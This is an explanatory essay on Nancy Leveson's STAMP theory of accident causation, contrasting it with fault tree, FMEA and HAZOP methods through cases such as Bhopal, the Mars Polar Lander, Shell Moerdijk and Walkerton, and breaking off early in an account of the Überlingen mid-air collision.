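# STAMP and the safety of interacting autonomous systems

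## Safety engineering before Leveson's systems approach

Safety engineering is the work of keeping machines, plants, vehicles and the organisations that run them from causing harm. For most of its history, engineers explained an accident by finding the part that broke or the person who made a mistake, and tried to prevent the next one by making parts and people more dependable. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought these methods no longer suited systems full of software, so she developed a broader theory of why accidents happen, called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). STAMP treats safety as a matter of controlling how a whole system behaves, so it can also cover accidents in which nothing broke.

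### Basic terms

Leveson (2011) uses automatic train doors for several examples in *Engineering a Safer World*, and they can also introduce the vocabulary of safety engineering.

A system is a set of parts that work together for some purpose. In a train's door system, the parts are the doors, their motors and locks, sensors and a computer. An analyst may also include the driver and the railway's operating rules. Everything outside the boundary the analyst draws is the system's environment.

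A loss is an outcome that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a passenger falling onto the track. Property damage or a failed mission can also be a loss. Leveson calls the event that causes the loss an "accident".

A hazard is a state of the system that, together with worst-case conditions around it, will lead to a loss. Open doors on a moving train are a hazard. Nobody gets hurt if the carriage is empty, but somebody probably will if a crowd is leaning on the doors. Engineers concentrate on hazards because they can design the doors but can't control the crowd.

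A controller, such as the door computer, is a person, program or organisation that acts on a process to keep it within limits. Feedback is the information the controller receives from the process, in this case the train's speed, the position of each door and whether anything is in the way.

### Accidents as chains of events

Traditional safety engineering explains an accident as a chain of events, each directly causing the next. In one of Leveson's examples, moisture corrodes a pressurised steel tank, the weakened tank bursts, and fragments injure someone standing nearby. Once engineers have identified the chain, they can try to break it by coating the steel, making it thicker, lowering the pressure as the tank ages, fitting a diaphragm that bursts before the tank does, or putting up a mesh screen to catch the fragments. Leveson accepts that this approach works well for simple physical failures.

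Hazard analysis is the search, before any accident, for the ways one could happen. Its standard methods carry over much of this picture.

Fault tree analysis works backward from one undesired event, such as a train door opening between stations, to its possible causes, which the analyst connects with logic gates. An OR gate means any one cause is enough, while an AND gate means all the causes must occur together, as when the lock breaks and the motor receives stray power. *Fault Tree Analysis*, a reference page from the engineering body IEEE, describes the causes as component failures and external events, so the method in its usual form assumes that some combination of these accounts for the loss. The analyst can also use the tree to calculate the event's probability. If the lock breaks on one trip in 1,000 and stray power reaches the motor on one trip in 10,000, and the two are independent,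 both happen on one trip in ten million.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the components and the ways each can fail (the lock sticks open, sticks shut or snaps), then works forward from each failure to its effect on the rest of the system. The analyst assumes that harm starts with a component failing.

HAZOP, the hazard and operability study, is common in the chemical industry. A team goes through a design piece by piece and asks what would happen if a quantity deviated from its intended value, for example "no flow" in a pipe that should carry coolant. Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), calls HAZOP very powerful and credits it with looking at deviations as well as failures. HAZOP still assumes that the design is safe when it operates as intended, and looks for danger in departures from that intention.

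An early calculation gave NASA such a low probability of mission success that the agency turned away from such calculations, according to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002). It relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The nuclear industry turned towards these calculations after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981), by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, became the leading guide. Fault trees can include more than broken parts. A guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has rules for adding human errors, maintenance and common-cause events, in which one cause disables several things at once.

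One of Leveson's objections in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) is that the analyst chooses the chain of events. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. The pilot had asked to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo and then typed "R" into the flight computer. The approach chart used that letter for Rozo, but the computer used it for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned toward the mountains. Those two events are undisputed, but Leveson lists seven ways to explain the link between them, each leading to a different repair. They include a pilot who did not check the new course, a chart and a computer that used different names, gaps in the airline's training and the absence of an international standard.

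The assumption that safeguards fail independently causes more serious trouble. In December 1984 the Union Carbide plant at Bhopal, India, released methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, and killed at least 2,000 people by conservative estimates. The refrigeration unit, vent scrubber, flare tower, water spouts and various instruments were all out of operation at once. If five independent safeguards are each out of operation one day in a hundred, all five will be out together one day in ten billion, and an analyst would dismiss the case. The safeguards at Bhopal were not independent, because the plant was losing money and its managers had switched off the refrigeration to save some and halved the maintenance and operating staff. A fault tree can include a common cause such as budget cuts, but the analyst has to think of it and then find a probability for it.

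### Studying the parts separately

These methods rely on a much older practice that Leveson calls analytic reduction, in which the analyst takes a system apart, studies the pieces, and adds up the results. It gives the right answer under three conditions. The parts must operate independently enough that separating them does not distort what the analyst sees. Each part must behave the same alone as it does in the whole, which rules out feedback loops between parts. The interactions must be simple enough to examine a pair at a time.

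Many physical structures come close to meeting these conditions. A gas does not, but averages describe it well because its molecules are so numerous and move almost randomly. Leveson follows the systems theorists in placing software, organisations and most large engineered systems between these two cases, in a category called "organised complexity". These systems have too many interactions to analyse completely and too much structure to describe with statistics.

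The train doors show how the conditions can fail to hold. Suppose the computer reopens a door whenever a sensor in the door's edge detects pressure, so that nobody gets trapped. The manufacturer tests the door on a bench and it works every time. Another team tests the train at speed, with the door sensors disconnected, and finds nothing wrong. Then the train enters a tunnel with the sensors connected, the change in air pressure squeezes the edge sensor, and the door opens. The hazard comes from combining a working sensor with a moving train, which neither test did.

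### Reliability and safety

In that story, the door did what its specification required. Engineers define reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions. Leveson defines safety as freedom from accidents. The two are easy to confuse because they often occur together.

A chemical plant can be reliable but unsafe if it makes its product on schedule for years while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood. An old railway semaphore, by contrast, could be unreliable and still safe. A cable held up the signal arm, and designers weighted the arm so that it fell to "stop" if the cable broke. The failure would delay trains without endangering them.

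Whether a door lock fails safely depends on the train it is on and the hazard passengers face. Doors that lock when the power fails protect passengers when the train is moving fast but trap them in a fire. Leveson notes that the two safety rules for train doors conflict: the doors must stay shut unless the train has stopped at a platform, and they must open anywhere in an emergency.

The difference between reliability and safety arguably depends on what counts as a requirement. If the plant's specification includes "release nothing toxic", the leaking plant is unreliable as well as unsafe, and the difference seems to disappear. Leveson keeps it by separating requirements, which come from the system's mission, from constraints on how it may pursue that mission. The terminology matters less than the practical difficulty of knowing what to write down. A reliability figure measures performance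 against the specification, so it doesn't show whether the specification is incomplete.

### The Mars Polar Lander

NASA launched the Mars Polar Lander in January 1999 and lost it that December during its descent to Mars. The lander was to use rocket engines for the last part of the descent, and they had to stop almost as soon as it touched the ground. According to the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, the craft might tip over if they ran for more than 50 milliseconds after touchdown. A magnetic sensor in each of the three legs would signal contact, and the flight software would then shut the engines down.

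The same sensors gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded earlier in the descent. The software most likely registered that signal as a touchdown and cut the engines when it began to act on the sensor data, about 40 metres up. The lander would then have hit the surface at 22 metres per second (about 50 miles per hour).

The lander sent no data during its descent, so this account is a reconstruction. A review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) reported in March 2000 that it had "little doubt" about the probable cause but could not rule out others.

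Leveson uses the case as her example of an accident in which every component met its requirements. The false signal was normal behaviour for the sensors, and the software responded to a touchdown signal as its engineers had been told it should. According to Dr. Dobb's, however, the engineers knew about the false signals and the software had an instruction to ignore them, but the instruction did not describe the signals and the programmers did not properly allow for them. Young, in *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, told the House Science Committee that no software requirement called for clearing spurious signals before using the sensor data. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) adds that no test plan called for checking immunity to them. So the code probably met its requirements as written, but the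 requirements did not cover a problem that people on the project knew about.

A full-scale test of the landing gear might have exposed the gap, but Spaceflight Now reported that a design error had left the touchdown sensors miswired, so they produced no signals when the legs unfolded. Young testified that the team did not repeat the test after correcting the wiring.

The case is also weaker evidence against the old methods than it first appears. After losing another Mars spacecraft in September 1999, JPL assembled more than 50 senior experts, who drew up a fault tree for the landing that included a premature signal from the touchdown sensors. They dropped the matter because the contractor, Lockheed Martin Astronautics, gave them a description of the software and its testing that raised no concern. A fault tree can therefore include a bad interaction between sound parts, but the experts lacked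 an accurate account of what the software would do with the signal.

### What software and automation changed

Traditional methods suit parts that wear out. Software does not wear out, and a second copy of a program will make the same mistake as the first, so the standard remedy, installing a spare, loses most of its value. Redundancy can even do harm. Leveson cites flight tests of a NASA experimental aircraft that had two versions of its control software. Every software problem in those tests came from the code that managed the redundancy, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly.

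Leveson argues that when software contributes to an accident, the fault nearly always lies in the requirements. An autopilot expert decides what an autopilot should do and explains it to a software engineer, who knows programs but not autopilots, and some of the information is lost. She cites a study of 387 errors that testers found in the software of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The dangerous errors came mostly from mistaken requirements and misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the craft. The study covers only two spacecraft, but its findings agree with what happened to the lander. Software also removes the physical limits that used to keep designs simple, so engineers can now build systems with more interactions than anyone can check.

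Operators who once worked the machinery directly, following a written procedure, now mostly supervise a computer that does so, and their mistakes tend to come from confusion about the system's state. In one Air Force system that Leveson describes, an operator sent a command to open a relief valve and saw the "open" light come on. The light showed only that power had reached the valve, which was still shut. Believing the valve was open, the operator did not open the backup valve, and there was an explosion. A probabilistic analysis had correctly shown that both valves were unlikely to fail together, but it did not cover how the light was wired.

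Many investigators would have recorded that as operator error. Statements that pilots cause 70 to 80 per cent of aircraft accidents are still common. Leveson distrusts such figures, partly because investigators are more likely to blame the operator when they know little about the accident. She asks instead why the action made sense to the person at the time. In the valve case, it made sense because of the light.

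### Where Leveson's answer came from

Leveson came to the subject soon after joining a computer science department, when Marion Moon, a safety engineer at Hughes Aircraft, phoned her about what he called a "software safety" problem on a torpedo project. By about 2000 she had decided that the field was making little progress because its basic assumptions no longer fitted the systems engineers were building, and she replaced them largely with ideas that were already decades old.

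Leveson's approach draws partly on systems theory, which began in the 1930s and 1940s and shaped engineering after the Second World War. Norbert Wiener worked on control and communication in machines, and Ludwig von Bertalanffy developed similar ideas in biology. Leveson took from systems theory the idea of an emergent property, which belongs to a whole and has no meaning for its individual parts. An apple, for example, has a shape that none of its cells has. She considers safety an emergent property.

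American aerospace engineers had already applied this kind of thinking to accidents and called it System Safety. The US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966, and investigators blamed most of the accidents on pilots. Some engineers argued in the 1950s that safety had to be part of the design, but the Air Force paid little attention until its new ballistic missiles began to blow up. The missiles carried no pilots, so these accidents could not be blamed on pilots. C. O. Miller, Jerome Lederer and Willie Hammer were among the pioneers of System Safety. Lederer, who directed safety for NASA's crewed flights, included managers' attitudes, labour relations and politics in the subject as early as 1968.

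The third source was Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher who studied safety in nuclear plants and other industries. He argued that organisations under pressure to cut costs drift toward the edge of safe operation, until an ordinary variation in a person's behaviour sets off an accident. He also analysed the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The people who designed the ship and the harbour, planned the cargo and set the timetable had each made sensible decisions given what they knew, but none could see how those decisions would combine. Rasmussen and his colleague Inge Svedung drew such systems as a stack of levels, from government through regulators and companies down to staff, with a chain of events at each level.

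Leveson published her model in *Safety Science* in April 2004 and at book length in *Engineering a Safer World* in 2011 (her later papers give 2012). The model keeps Rasmussen's levels but replaces the chains of events with control and feedback.

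## STAMP: safety treated as a control problem

Leveson bases STAMP on limits to a system's behaviour rather than on events. She considers a system safe as long as someone or something keeps it within those limits, and she attributes accidents to inadequate control. The theory's three basic concepts are safety constraints, the safety control structure and process models.

### The three concepts

A safety constraint is a limit on a system's behaviour that must hold for the system to avoid a hazard. At Bhopal, the constraint was that methyl isocyanate must not touch water. Engineers begin with constraints on the whole system and work out narrower ones for its parts. One of Leveson's examples is a chemical reactor that must stay below a certain temperature. If the designers cool it with a water condenser, water must be flowing whenever catalyst enters the reactor. If they then use a computer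 to control the valves, its program must keep the water valve open whenever the catalyst valve is open.

Some safety constraints can be enforced without a computer. For example, a designer can protect people from a high-power outlet by running its circuit through the door that covers it, so that opening the door breaks the circuit. Leveson calls this a passive control because it works by being there. An active control for the same outlet needs a sensor to detect the open door and a controller to send the command that cuts the power. Active controls can be lighter and more flexible, and they work over long distances, but they can go wrong in many more ways.

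The safety control structure is the hierarchy of controllers that enforce the safety constraints. In a regulated American industry, Congress is at the top, followed by regulators, company management, operations managers, operators and the automatic controllers that act on the machinery. Each level imposes constraints on the one below through laws, standards, budgets, procedures or commands, and gets feedback through reports, audits and measurements. Leveson draws one hierarchy for developing a system and another for operating it, with links between them. For example, an aircraft manufacturer has to tell airlines what it assumed about how they would use the aircraft, and the airlines have to report how the aircraft performs.

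Leveson counts company culture and even self-interest as controls, along with direct orders. In her view, safety requires somebody to be responsible for each constraint, but it doesn't always require a government regulator.

A process model consists of what a controller takes to be the current state of the system it controls, how the system's variables should relate to each other, and how the state can change. A thermostat's model needs little more than the current and desired temperatures, while controlling air traffic takes a very large model. In a person, the process model is a mental model. Managers have them too. For example, the manager of an oil refinery needs to know the condition of its safety equipment and how well trained its staff are.

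### Inside one control loop

The train doors from the previous section show how these pieces fit together. When a train stops at a platform, sensors report zero speed and a platform alongside, and the door computer updates its process model. The computer then runs its control algorithm, the procedure for choosing an action, which checks the model against the constraint on when the doors may open. If the constraint is met, the computer sends the command to open. Motors (the actuators) move the doors, sensors report the new door positions, and the cycle starts again. Outside disturbances, such as a passenger leaning on a door, can interfere at any point.

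Control theory sets four conditions for a loop like this to work. One is that the controller has a goal, which in STAMP means the constraints it has to enforce. In an accident at a chemical reactor in England, nobody had told the programmers that the water valve had to open before the catalyst valve, and they apparently thought the order didn't matter.

The controller must also be able to act. Leveson mentions an aircraft whose pilots knew they had to brake after landing but could not, because the computer had not registered the landing and overrode them.

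A controller needs an accurate model of the process it controls. The captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the mooring because he thought the ferry's doors were shut, but they were open.

Finally, a controller has to be able to observe the process. Before the crash near Cali, the cockpit displays left out navigation points behind the aircraft. This helped keep the crew from realising they had already passed the one they were looking for. A controller that cannot observe the process usually develops a wrong model of it. Bad training or a programmer's mistaken assumption can also make the model wrong from the start.

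When control breaks down, the controller may give a command that creates a hazard or fail to give one that safety requires. It may also act too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stop too soon or continue too long. Analysts use STPA, the hazard analysis method built on STAMP, to look for these unsafe control actions before an accident happens.

### Where control goes wrong

Leveson classifies the flaws behind unsafe control by following the loop round and looking at each point where it can break.

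A controller may receive wrong inputs from a higher level of control. In April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The fighter pilots had new jam-resistant radios, whose transmissions older radios could not pick up, and a list of the aircraft types for which they should switch to the ordinary mode. The Black Hawks had old radios but were missing from the list, so their crews could not hear the fighters' calls.

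The control algorithm may be unsafe, sometimes because the designers got it wrong, but often because the process it controls has changed since they wrote it. The Ariane 5 rocket used the same software as the Ariane 4 to track its motion but flew a different path, and it was lost shortly after launch. Similarly, the designers of heart pacemakers assumed that the patient would be an adult lying quietly in a doctor's office while the doctor adjusted the device, but doctors later began to give pacemakers to children. Leveson uses the psychologist Jacques Leplat's term "asynchronous evolution" for cases in which one part of a system changes and the others don't change to match.

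The process model may be wrong, which Leveson considers the most common flaw in accidents where parts that work properly interact badly. On the Ariane 5, the motion-tracking unit sent an error message and the steering software read it as flight data, so the rocket's computer gave the engine nozzles an unsafe command. Developers' models of their own work can be wrong too. A typing error in a data file caused the loss of a US Milstar military satellite. Each testing group assumed another group was testing the software with the real file, and none was.

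The controller may also give the right command but the command may not be carried out, because the signal is lost, a valve sticks or the power is off. STAMP includes the component failures of traditional safety engineering here. Leveson still expects the analyst to find out why the part failed and why the failure caused harm, which may lead back to maintenance or manufacturing.

Delays can upset any part of the control loop. Actuators take time to respond, the process takes time to change, and sensors report only at intervals, so a controller may have to act before feedback shows that action is necessary. Operators of a public water supply can quickly measure leftover chlorine to get a rough idea of whether the water is safe. Laboratory samples are more accurate, but people may have drunk the water before the results arrive. At higher levels of control, a new safety standard can take years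 to write, and the technology may have changed by the time it appears.

Some flaws occur only when there are two or more controllers, such as when their commands conflict. Human controllers also work under pressures that are hard to show in a control-loop diagram, and in 2011 Leveson thought it was too early to classify them.

### Drift toward danger

A control structure can also decay while everyone in it does their job normally. *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (Leveson, 2004) describes how a series of decisions and adaptations can move a system into a state where almost any slight error can cause a major loss, without anyone having decided to take that risk. For example, a manager who postpones maintenance sees the saving immediately but may not see the lost safety margin. If nothing goes wrong, postponing it again looks reasonable.

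The Bhopal plant drifted in this way. The release began after a maintenance worker left out a disk that should have sealed a pipe during washing, and Leveson argues that something else would have set off an accident if he had put it in. A similar leak the year before, with much milder consequences, gives her argument some support. But nobody can rerun Bhopal without the worker's mistake, and investigators are much more likely to study plants where drift ended in disaster than plants that recovered. This makes it hard to test her claim in *Engineering a Safer World* that an accident eventually becomes inevitable unless someone notices the risk and reduces it.

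The practical argument holds even if drift isn't inevitable. Rasmussen thought drift should be partly predictable because cost pressure pushes people in a consistent direction. Leveson concludes that engineers should write down the assumptions a design's safety depends on and keep checking whether they are still true. The pacemakers' manufacturers could have noted "adult patients only" and reopened the analysis when that changed.

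### The explosion at Shell Moerdijk

CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is Leveson's method for investigating accidents using STAMP. The analyst identifies the hazards and constraints and draws the control structure as it was at the time of the accident. The analyst then examines the physical process, listing what failed, what interacted badly and why the safeguards did not help. Moving up the control structure one controller at a time, the analyst records each controller's responsibilities, its unsafe actions or omissions, and the beliefs and circumstances that made them seem sensible. The analyst also considers communication, culture and changes over time before recommending repairs.

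Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* applies the method to an explosion at a chemical plant in the Netherlands, a case she returned to in 2026. She worked from the official report, the Dutch Safety Board's *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015), and had to guess at parts of Shell's organisation, so her account of the reactor is better supported than her account of the management.

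On the evening of 3 June 2014, operators were restarting a unit with two reactors after a short shutdown to replace the catalyst, which came in pellets containing copper, chromium and barium. They had to wet and warm the pellets by circulating ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid, through the reactors. A flow of nitrogen was supposed to help spread the liquid evenly, but there was too little nitrogen and the ethylbenzene flow was unstable, so some pellets stayed dry. The ethylbenzene reacted with a barium compound in the pellets and gave off heat. The liquid carried the heat away from the wet pellets, but the dry patches became very hot, and the reactors had too few temperature sensors to detect them. In the heat, the ethylbenzene also began to react with copper oxide, which released gas.

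At 22:16 an automatic safeguard closed the line to the flare, where the plant burned off excess gas, because the liquid in one vessel had risen too high. This kept liquid out of the flare, as the designers intended, but it also trapped the gas. At about 22:47 the pressure began to climb from its normal 7 bar, and within two minutes it had passed the reactors' collapse pressure of at least 93 bar. The relief valves were not designed for such a fast rise. One reactor exploded, and an attached vessel exploded 20 seconds later. Debris landed up to 800 metres away, and the blast and burning pellets injured two people.

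Leveson uses the case to show that an accident can happen while the protection devices work as designed. That is mostly right, with one possible exception. The unit's control system reset itself after the first alarm for a very high liquid level that night but not after the second, which left the gas line closed. The Dutch Safety Board could not work out why. Leveson's 2026 paper treats the missing reset as a design decision, but her earlier analysis describes the system as meant to step in after such an alarm and recommends examining the software closely. If the earlier analysis is correct, at least one safeguard did not work as designed.

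#### What the operators believed

The operators made several decisions that look bad in hindsight. They started heating after only 45 minutes of stable circulation, turned up the heat about half an hour later because the temperature seemed to be rising too slowly, and continued despite the alarms.

Leveson attributes these decisions to what the operators knew. The unit went through this kind of restart only once every three or four years, and neither the panel operator nor the team leader had done one before. The control system was set up for normal production and gave them little help. Their screens showed the temperature but not how fast it was rising. Alarms and unstable flows had been normal during earlier restarts, so the operators expected them.

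Their written instructions were also wrong. The design data limited heating to 30°C an hour, but the instructions left this out, and the operators and a process engineer agreed on 50°C. The instructions also left out the nitrogen flow the designers had calculated, 475 kilograms an hour. Operators had written the instructions from a 2011 version, which others had adapted from a 2007 version, and had not used the original design book because they found it too hard to understand. According to Shell, the operators followed the start-up procedures correctly.

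#### The untested catalyst

Everyone involved, from the operators to the designers, believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. *Explosions at Shell Moerdijk the report*, published by the Dutch engineers' institution KIVI, traces this belief to a 1977 test at 130°C with the catalyst then in use. Shell tested a new catalyst in 1999 and 2000, but mainly under production conditions. In 2011 the manufacturer changed its process, after which the catalyst pellets contained considerably more of a reactive form of chromium. The safety sheet listed the new composition but did not highlight the change. When Shell's staff assessed the catalyst in 2014, they assumed it had the same properties as the old one and did no laboratory tests.

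In KIVI's *Boom what happened*, Marion den Hollander, a senior safety engineer at Shell, explains that the company left this reaction out of its tests for runaway reactions because it considered the liquid inert. Testing the reaction could have corrected that mistaken belief.

Shell also missed a warning from Nanhai in China, where a unit of the same design had a runaway reaction during heating in 2010. The temperature rose hundreds of degrees above the design limit. The operators suspected the ethylbenzene, but Shell's investigators blamed a hydrogen leak, and the company did not revisit its assumption about ethylbenzene.

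#### Management and the regulator

Shell had a procedure for reviewing changes, but Leveson found that its managers did not apply it properly to the catalyst, the heating rate or the nitrogen flow. A safety report from 2000 required experienced operators for start-ups, but two people without that experience were assigned. Dutch law required the plant to analyse ten accident scenarios. None of the ten that Shell analysed involved this unit, because its analysts considered the unit low-risk. Managers judged safety mainly by the number of leaks, which had fallen sharply. That number gave them no information about a reaction they thought was impossible.

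Shell therefore had several layers of review at Moerdijk, but they were not independent because they all relied on the same belief. Bhopal also had a problem with independence, though the common cause there was not a belief.

The regulators left companies to find their own shortcomings, partly for lack of resources. Inspectors came once a year to check that Shell had the right documents, and made a few spot checks on whether staff followed them. According to Leveson, they did not notice, or did not react, when Shell departed from its own safety system. In STAMP's terms, the regulators got better feedback about Shell's paperwork than about the plant.

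### An explanation that fits every accident

Leveson writes that all accidents have the same root cause, a safety control structure that was inadequate to prevent them. This is true by definition. The structure's purpose is to prevent losses, so any loss shows that it was inadequate, and no accident could count against the theory. Leveson has made a similar complaint about MORT, a method from the 1970s that gives investigators a checklist of hundreds of questions, such as whether top executives showed a visible concern for safety. She thought it too general to be very useful.

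She defends STAMP by arguing that the control structure gives the investigator particular places to look. The Moerdijk analysis raised several dozen questions that the official report had left open, including who chose the operators and why the control system did not help with start-ups. She also notes that a STAMP analysis of the Cali crash includes all seven competing explanations, each at the level where it belongs. That shows the analysis is thorough, but also that the theory rules out little.

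The specific claims in an analysis can still be wrong, and Nanhai provides a rough check on some of them. The operators there circulated the liquid for six hours before heating it, they could feed nitrogen into both reactors, and someone opened the gas line in time. The unit had a runaway reaction but did not explode, which suggests that these controls would have mattered at Moerdijk. The comparison is imperfect because the central pump at Nanhai also broke down, and by luck this helped prevent an explosion.

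Analysts may be able to find such things without STAMP. Leveson wrote her Moerdijk analysis for a European Union exercise in which analysts applied different methods to the same accident. In a working paper from the exercise, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2018), she states that CAST gives much more useful information than other methods, and two of the other analysts ask for proof. One of them had used AcciMap, a diagram of causes based on Rasmussen's levels, and had also noticed that the official report contained little about senior managers' decisions. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, lists lessons that overlap heavily with Leveson's, such as testing for dangerous reactions, reviewing every change and designing control systems for start-up. It cites both her analysis and the official report.

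The objection is right that "inadequate control" explains nothing by itself. STAMP is better understood as a way of organising an investigation, so its value depends on whether its users find more than people who use other methods.

### Root causes and responsibility

Leveson rejects the search for a root cause because an investigator can always trace the causes back another step. Investigators choose where to stop for practical reasons, and when they want to assign blame, they tend to stop at the first person who seems suitable. At Moerdijk that would probably have been the panel operator. She argues that blame is a legal and moral matter rather than an engineering one, and that people hide information when they fear being blamed.

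The worry is that nobody has to answer for an accident if every level contributed to it. The investigation of the Black Hawk shootdown identified 130 factors, but the military court-martialled only one officer, who was acquitted. Leveson comments that knowing more about an accident makes it harder to hold one person responsible and easier to prevent the next accident. She also accepts that STAMP models will probably not be useful in lawsuits. The families of the 26 people killed might reasonably want more than help in preventing future accidents.

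Her better answer is that a CAST analyst records each controller's responsibilities before considering what it did, which makes it harder for a senior manager to hide behind an operator's mistake. The Netherlands also shows that a country can investigate causes and assign guilt separately. The Dutch Safety Board investigates causes without addressing guilt. Prosecutors then took Shell to court, arguing that it had not done all it could to prevent the explosion (DutchNews.nl, 2019). The court found Shell guilty of breaking working-conditions and environmental law and fined it €2.5 million in a case that also covered a later leak of toxic gas, according to NL Times' *Shell fined €2.5 million for Moerdijk explosion* (2019). The judges had to decide whether Shell had taken sufficient measures, which did not require them to identify a single root cause.

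Leveson goes too far, though, when she calls blame "the enemy of safety". Her own control-structure diagram includes courts and legal penalties among the controls on companies. Punishing the panel operator at Moerdijk might only have taught other operators to keep quiet, but a fine gives the company's directors a reason to check whether their staff review changes properly.

A more practical complaint is that investigators can spend too long searching for distant causes. Groeneweg and van Dijk (2011), in *Is de slingerbeweging te ver doorgeslagen?*, take up a 1997 remark by the psychologist James Reason that the pendulum "may have swung too far" toward factors remote from the accident. Van Dijk worked for Shell, which had an interest in the question. Leveson also lists the length of CAST's results as a drawback in the Joint Research Centre paper. Some members of the US National Transportation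 Safety Board objected to the number of recommendations in a CAST analysis of an Asiana Airlines crash at San Francisco. Following the injury researcher William Haddon, Leveson proposes ranking repairs by how many future losses they would prevent rather than by how much each factor contributed to the last loss. This is sensible, but someone still has to estimate those future losses, which gets harder as the list grows.

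## Hazards that arise from interaction

A train door that had worked in every bench test opened in a tunnel. Because of cases like this, Leveson calls safety an emergent property, meaning a property of the whole system. The term "emergent" has other meanings, some of which would be a poor basis for engineering.

### What emergence means

Leveson gives the example of a valve in a plant. An engineer can measure the valve's reliability in isolation, but cannot judge whether it is safe without knowing which pipe it is in and what else depends on it.

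An emergent hazard in Leveson's sense can be predictable, although people often use "emergent" for behaviour that nobody predicted. Friendly fire, for example, is emergent because it depends on how forces on the same side interact, but armies know it well and plan against it.

Some philosophers make the much stronger claim that knowledge of the parts could never explain certain wholes. Leveson's wording sometimes suggests this, as when she calls emergent properties "irreducible", but she also says that an apple's shape can eventually be explained by its cells. Engineers need only the weaker claim that someone who knows the parts and how they connect can explain an accident that someone who studied the parts one at a time would miss. If the stronger claim were true of safety, hazard analysis would be hopeless, because analysts have only the parts and their connections to work from.

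### A line of automated vehicles

In an example with invented numbers, automated vehicles travel in single file at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), each adjusting its speed to the one in front. When the vehicle ahead slows briefly, the follower reacts late and slows by 10 per cent more than it did. If the leader's speed dips by 1 m/s, the first follower's dips by 1.1 m/s, the second's by 1.21 m/s, and the *n*th follower's by 1.1ⁿ m/s. The tenth follower therefore slows by about 2.6 m/s, the twentieth by about 6.7 m/s, and the thirty-fourth has to stop.

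Every vehicle follows its own rule correctly. A manufacturer that tests one follower behind one leader sees an extra dip in speed of 0.1 m/s and has little reason to worry. The hazard comes from the line of vehicles as a whole, but anyone who knows the 10 per cent figure can predict it with simple arithmetic.

The line's designers can also derive a safety constraint from this arithmetic, which is that no follower may enlarge a dip. If each follower reduced the dip by 10 per cent instead, the twentieth would slow by only 0.12 m/s. If the two kinds of vehicle alternated, each pair would multiply the dip by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and the twentieth would slow by about 0.9 m/s. A vehicle that is dangerous among its own kind can therefore be fairly harmless in mixed traffic, so nobody can certify it without knowing what will drive around it. Real vehicles would not enlarge every dip by a fixed percentage,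 so the example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't estimate the risk on a real road.

### Overlaps, boundaries and mismatched models

Some hazards come from how people or machines divide control. The psychologist Leplat suggested that accidents are most likely in overlap areas, where two or more controllers act on the same process, and in boundary areas, where they control separate but adjoining processes.

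The cockpit of an airliner is an overlap area. On an Airbus A320 approaching Bangalore, India, the pilot switched off his flight director, which displays steering guidance, and assumed the copilot would do the same. With both off, the automatic throttle would have controlled the airspeed. But the copilot left his on, so the aircraft entered a different mode when the crew selected a lower altitude. The mismatch contributed to a crash short of the runway.

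Leplat's example of a boundary area is a steelworks where accidents were frequent between the blast furnace and transport departments. A signal that showed transport workers the state of the furnace stopped working, and each department waited for the other to repair it. Another researcher, Faverge, linked such problems to the number of management levels between the workers and their nearest common manager.

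Leplat also cited a study of the steel industry in which 67 per cent of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas of shared activity, although these were a small percentage of all areas. Leveson repeats the figure but doesn't give the exact percentage of areas that were shared, so the relative risk can't be calculated. The figure is a good reason to look for hazards in shared areas first, but it doesn't prove that sharing caused the incidents, because the work in those areas may have been more difficult.

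Controllers that share a process need process models that agree with each other as well as with the process. The two pilots at Bangalore had different beliefs about which mode the aircraft would enter. Models often stop agreeing after a change, which is why asynchronous evolution matters when there are several controllers. In 1998 ground staff lost contact with the solar observatory SOHO, partly because nobody had told the operators about a change to the procedure for slowing its gyroscopes.

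*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes the contamination of drinking water at Walkerton in Ontario, Canada, which made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The province had closed a government laboratory that tested drinking water, and private companies had taken over the testing. Nobody required the companies to report bacterial contamination to the responsible ministries, so the ministries lost the feedback they needed to oversee the water supply.

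Analysts have since developed ways to look for these coordination hazards in advance, but two aircraft accidents illustrate them most clearly.

### The collision over Überlingen

Late on 1 July 2002, two aircraft were approaching the same point at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a summary by the US aviation regulator, identifies them as a Bashkirian Airlines flight from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board and a DHL cargo flight from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. Both aircraft had TCAS, a collision avoidance system that exchanges signals with other aircraft. If two aircraft come too close, TCAS commands one crew to climb and the other to descend.

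Air traffic controllers in Zurich were responsible for keeping the aircraft far enough apart that TCAS would never have to act. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructs what happened. One of the two controllers on duty had gone to rest, a custom that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians were working on the computers, so the radar ran in a reduced mode without its visual warning of conflicts. They had also switched off the main telephone system, and the backup had a fault.

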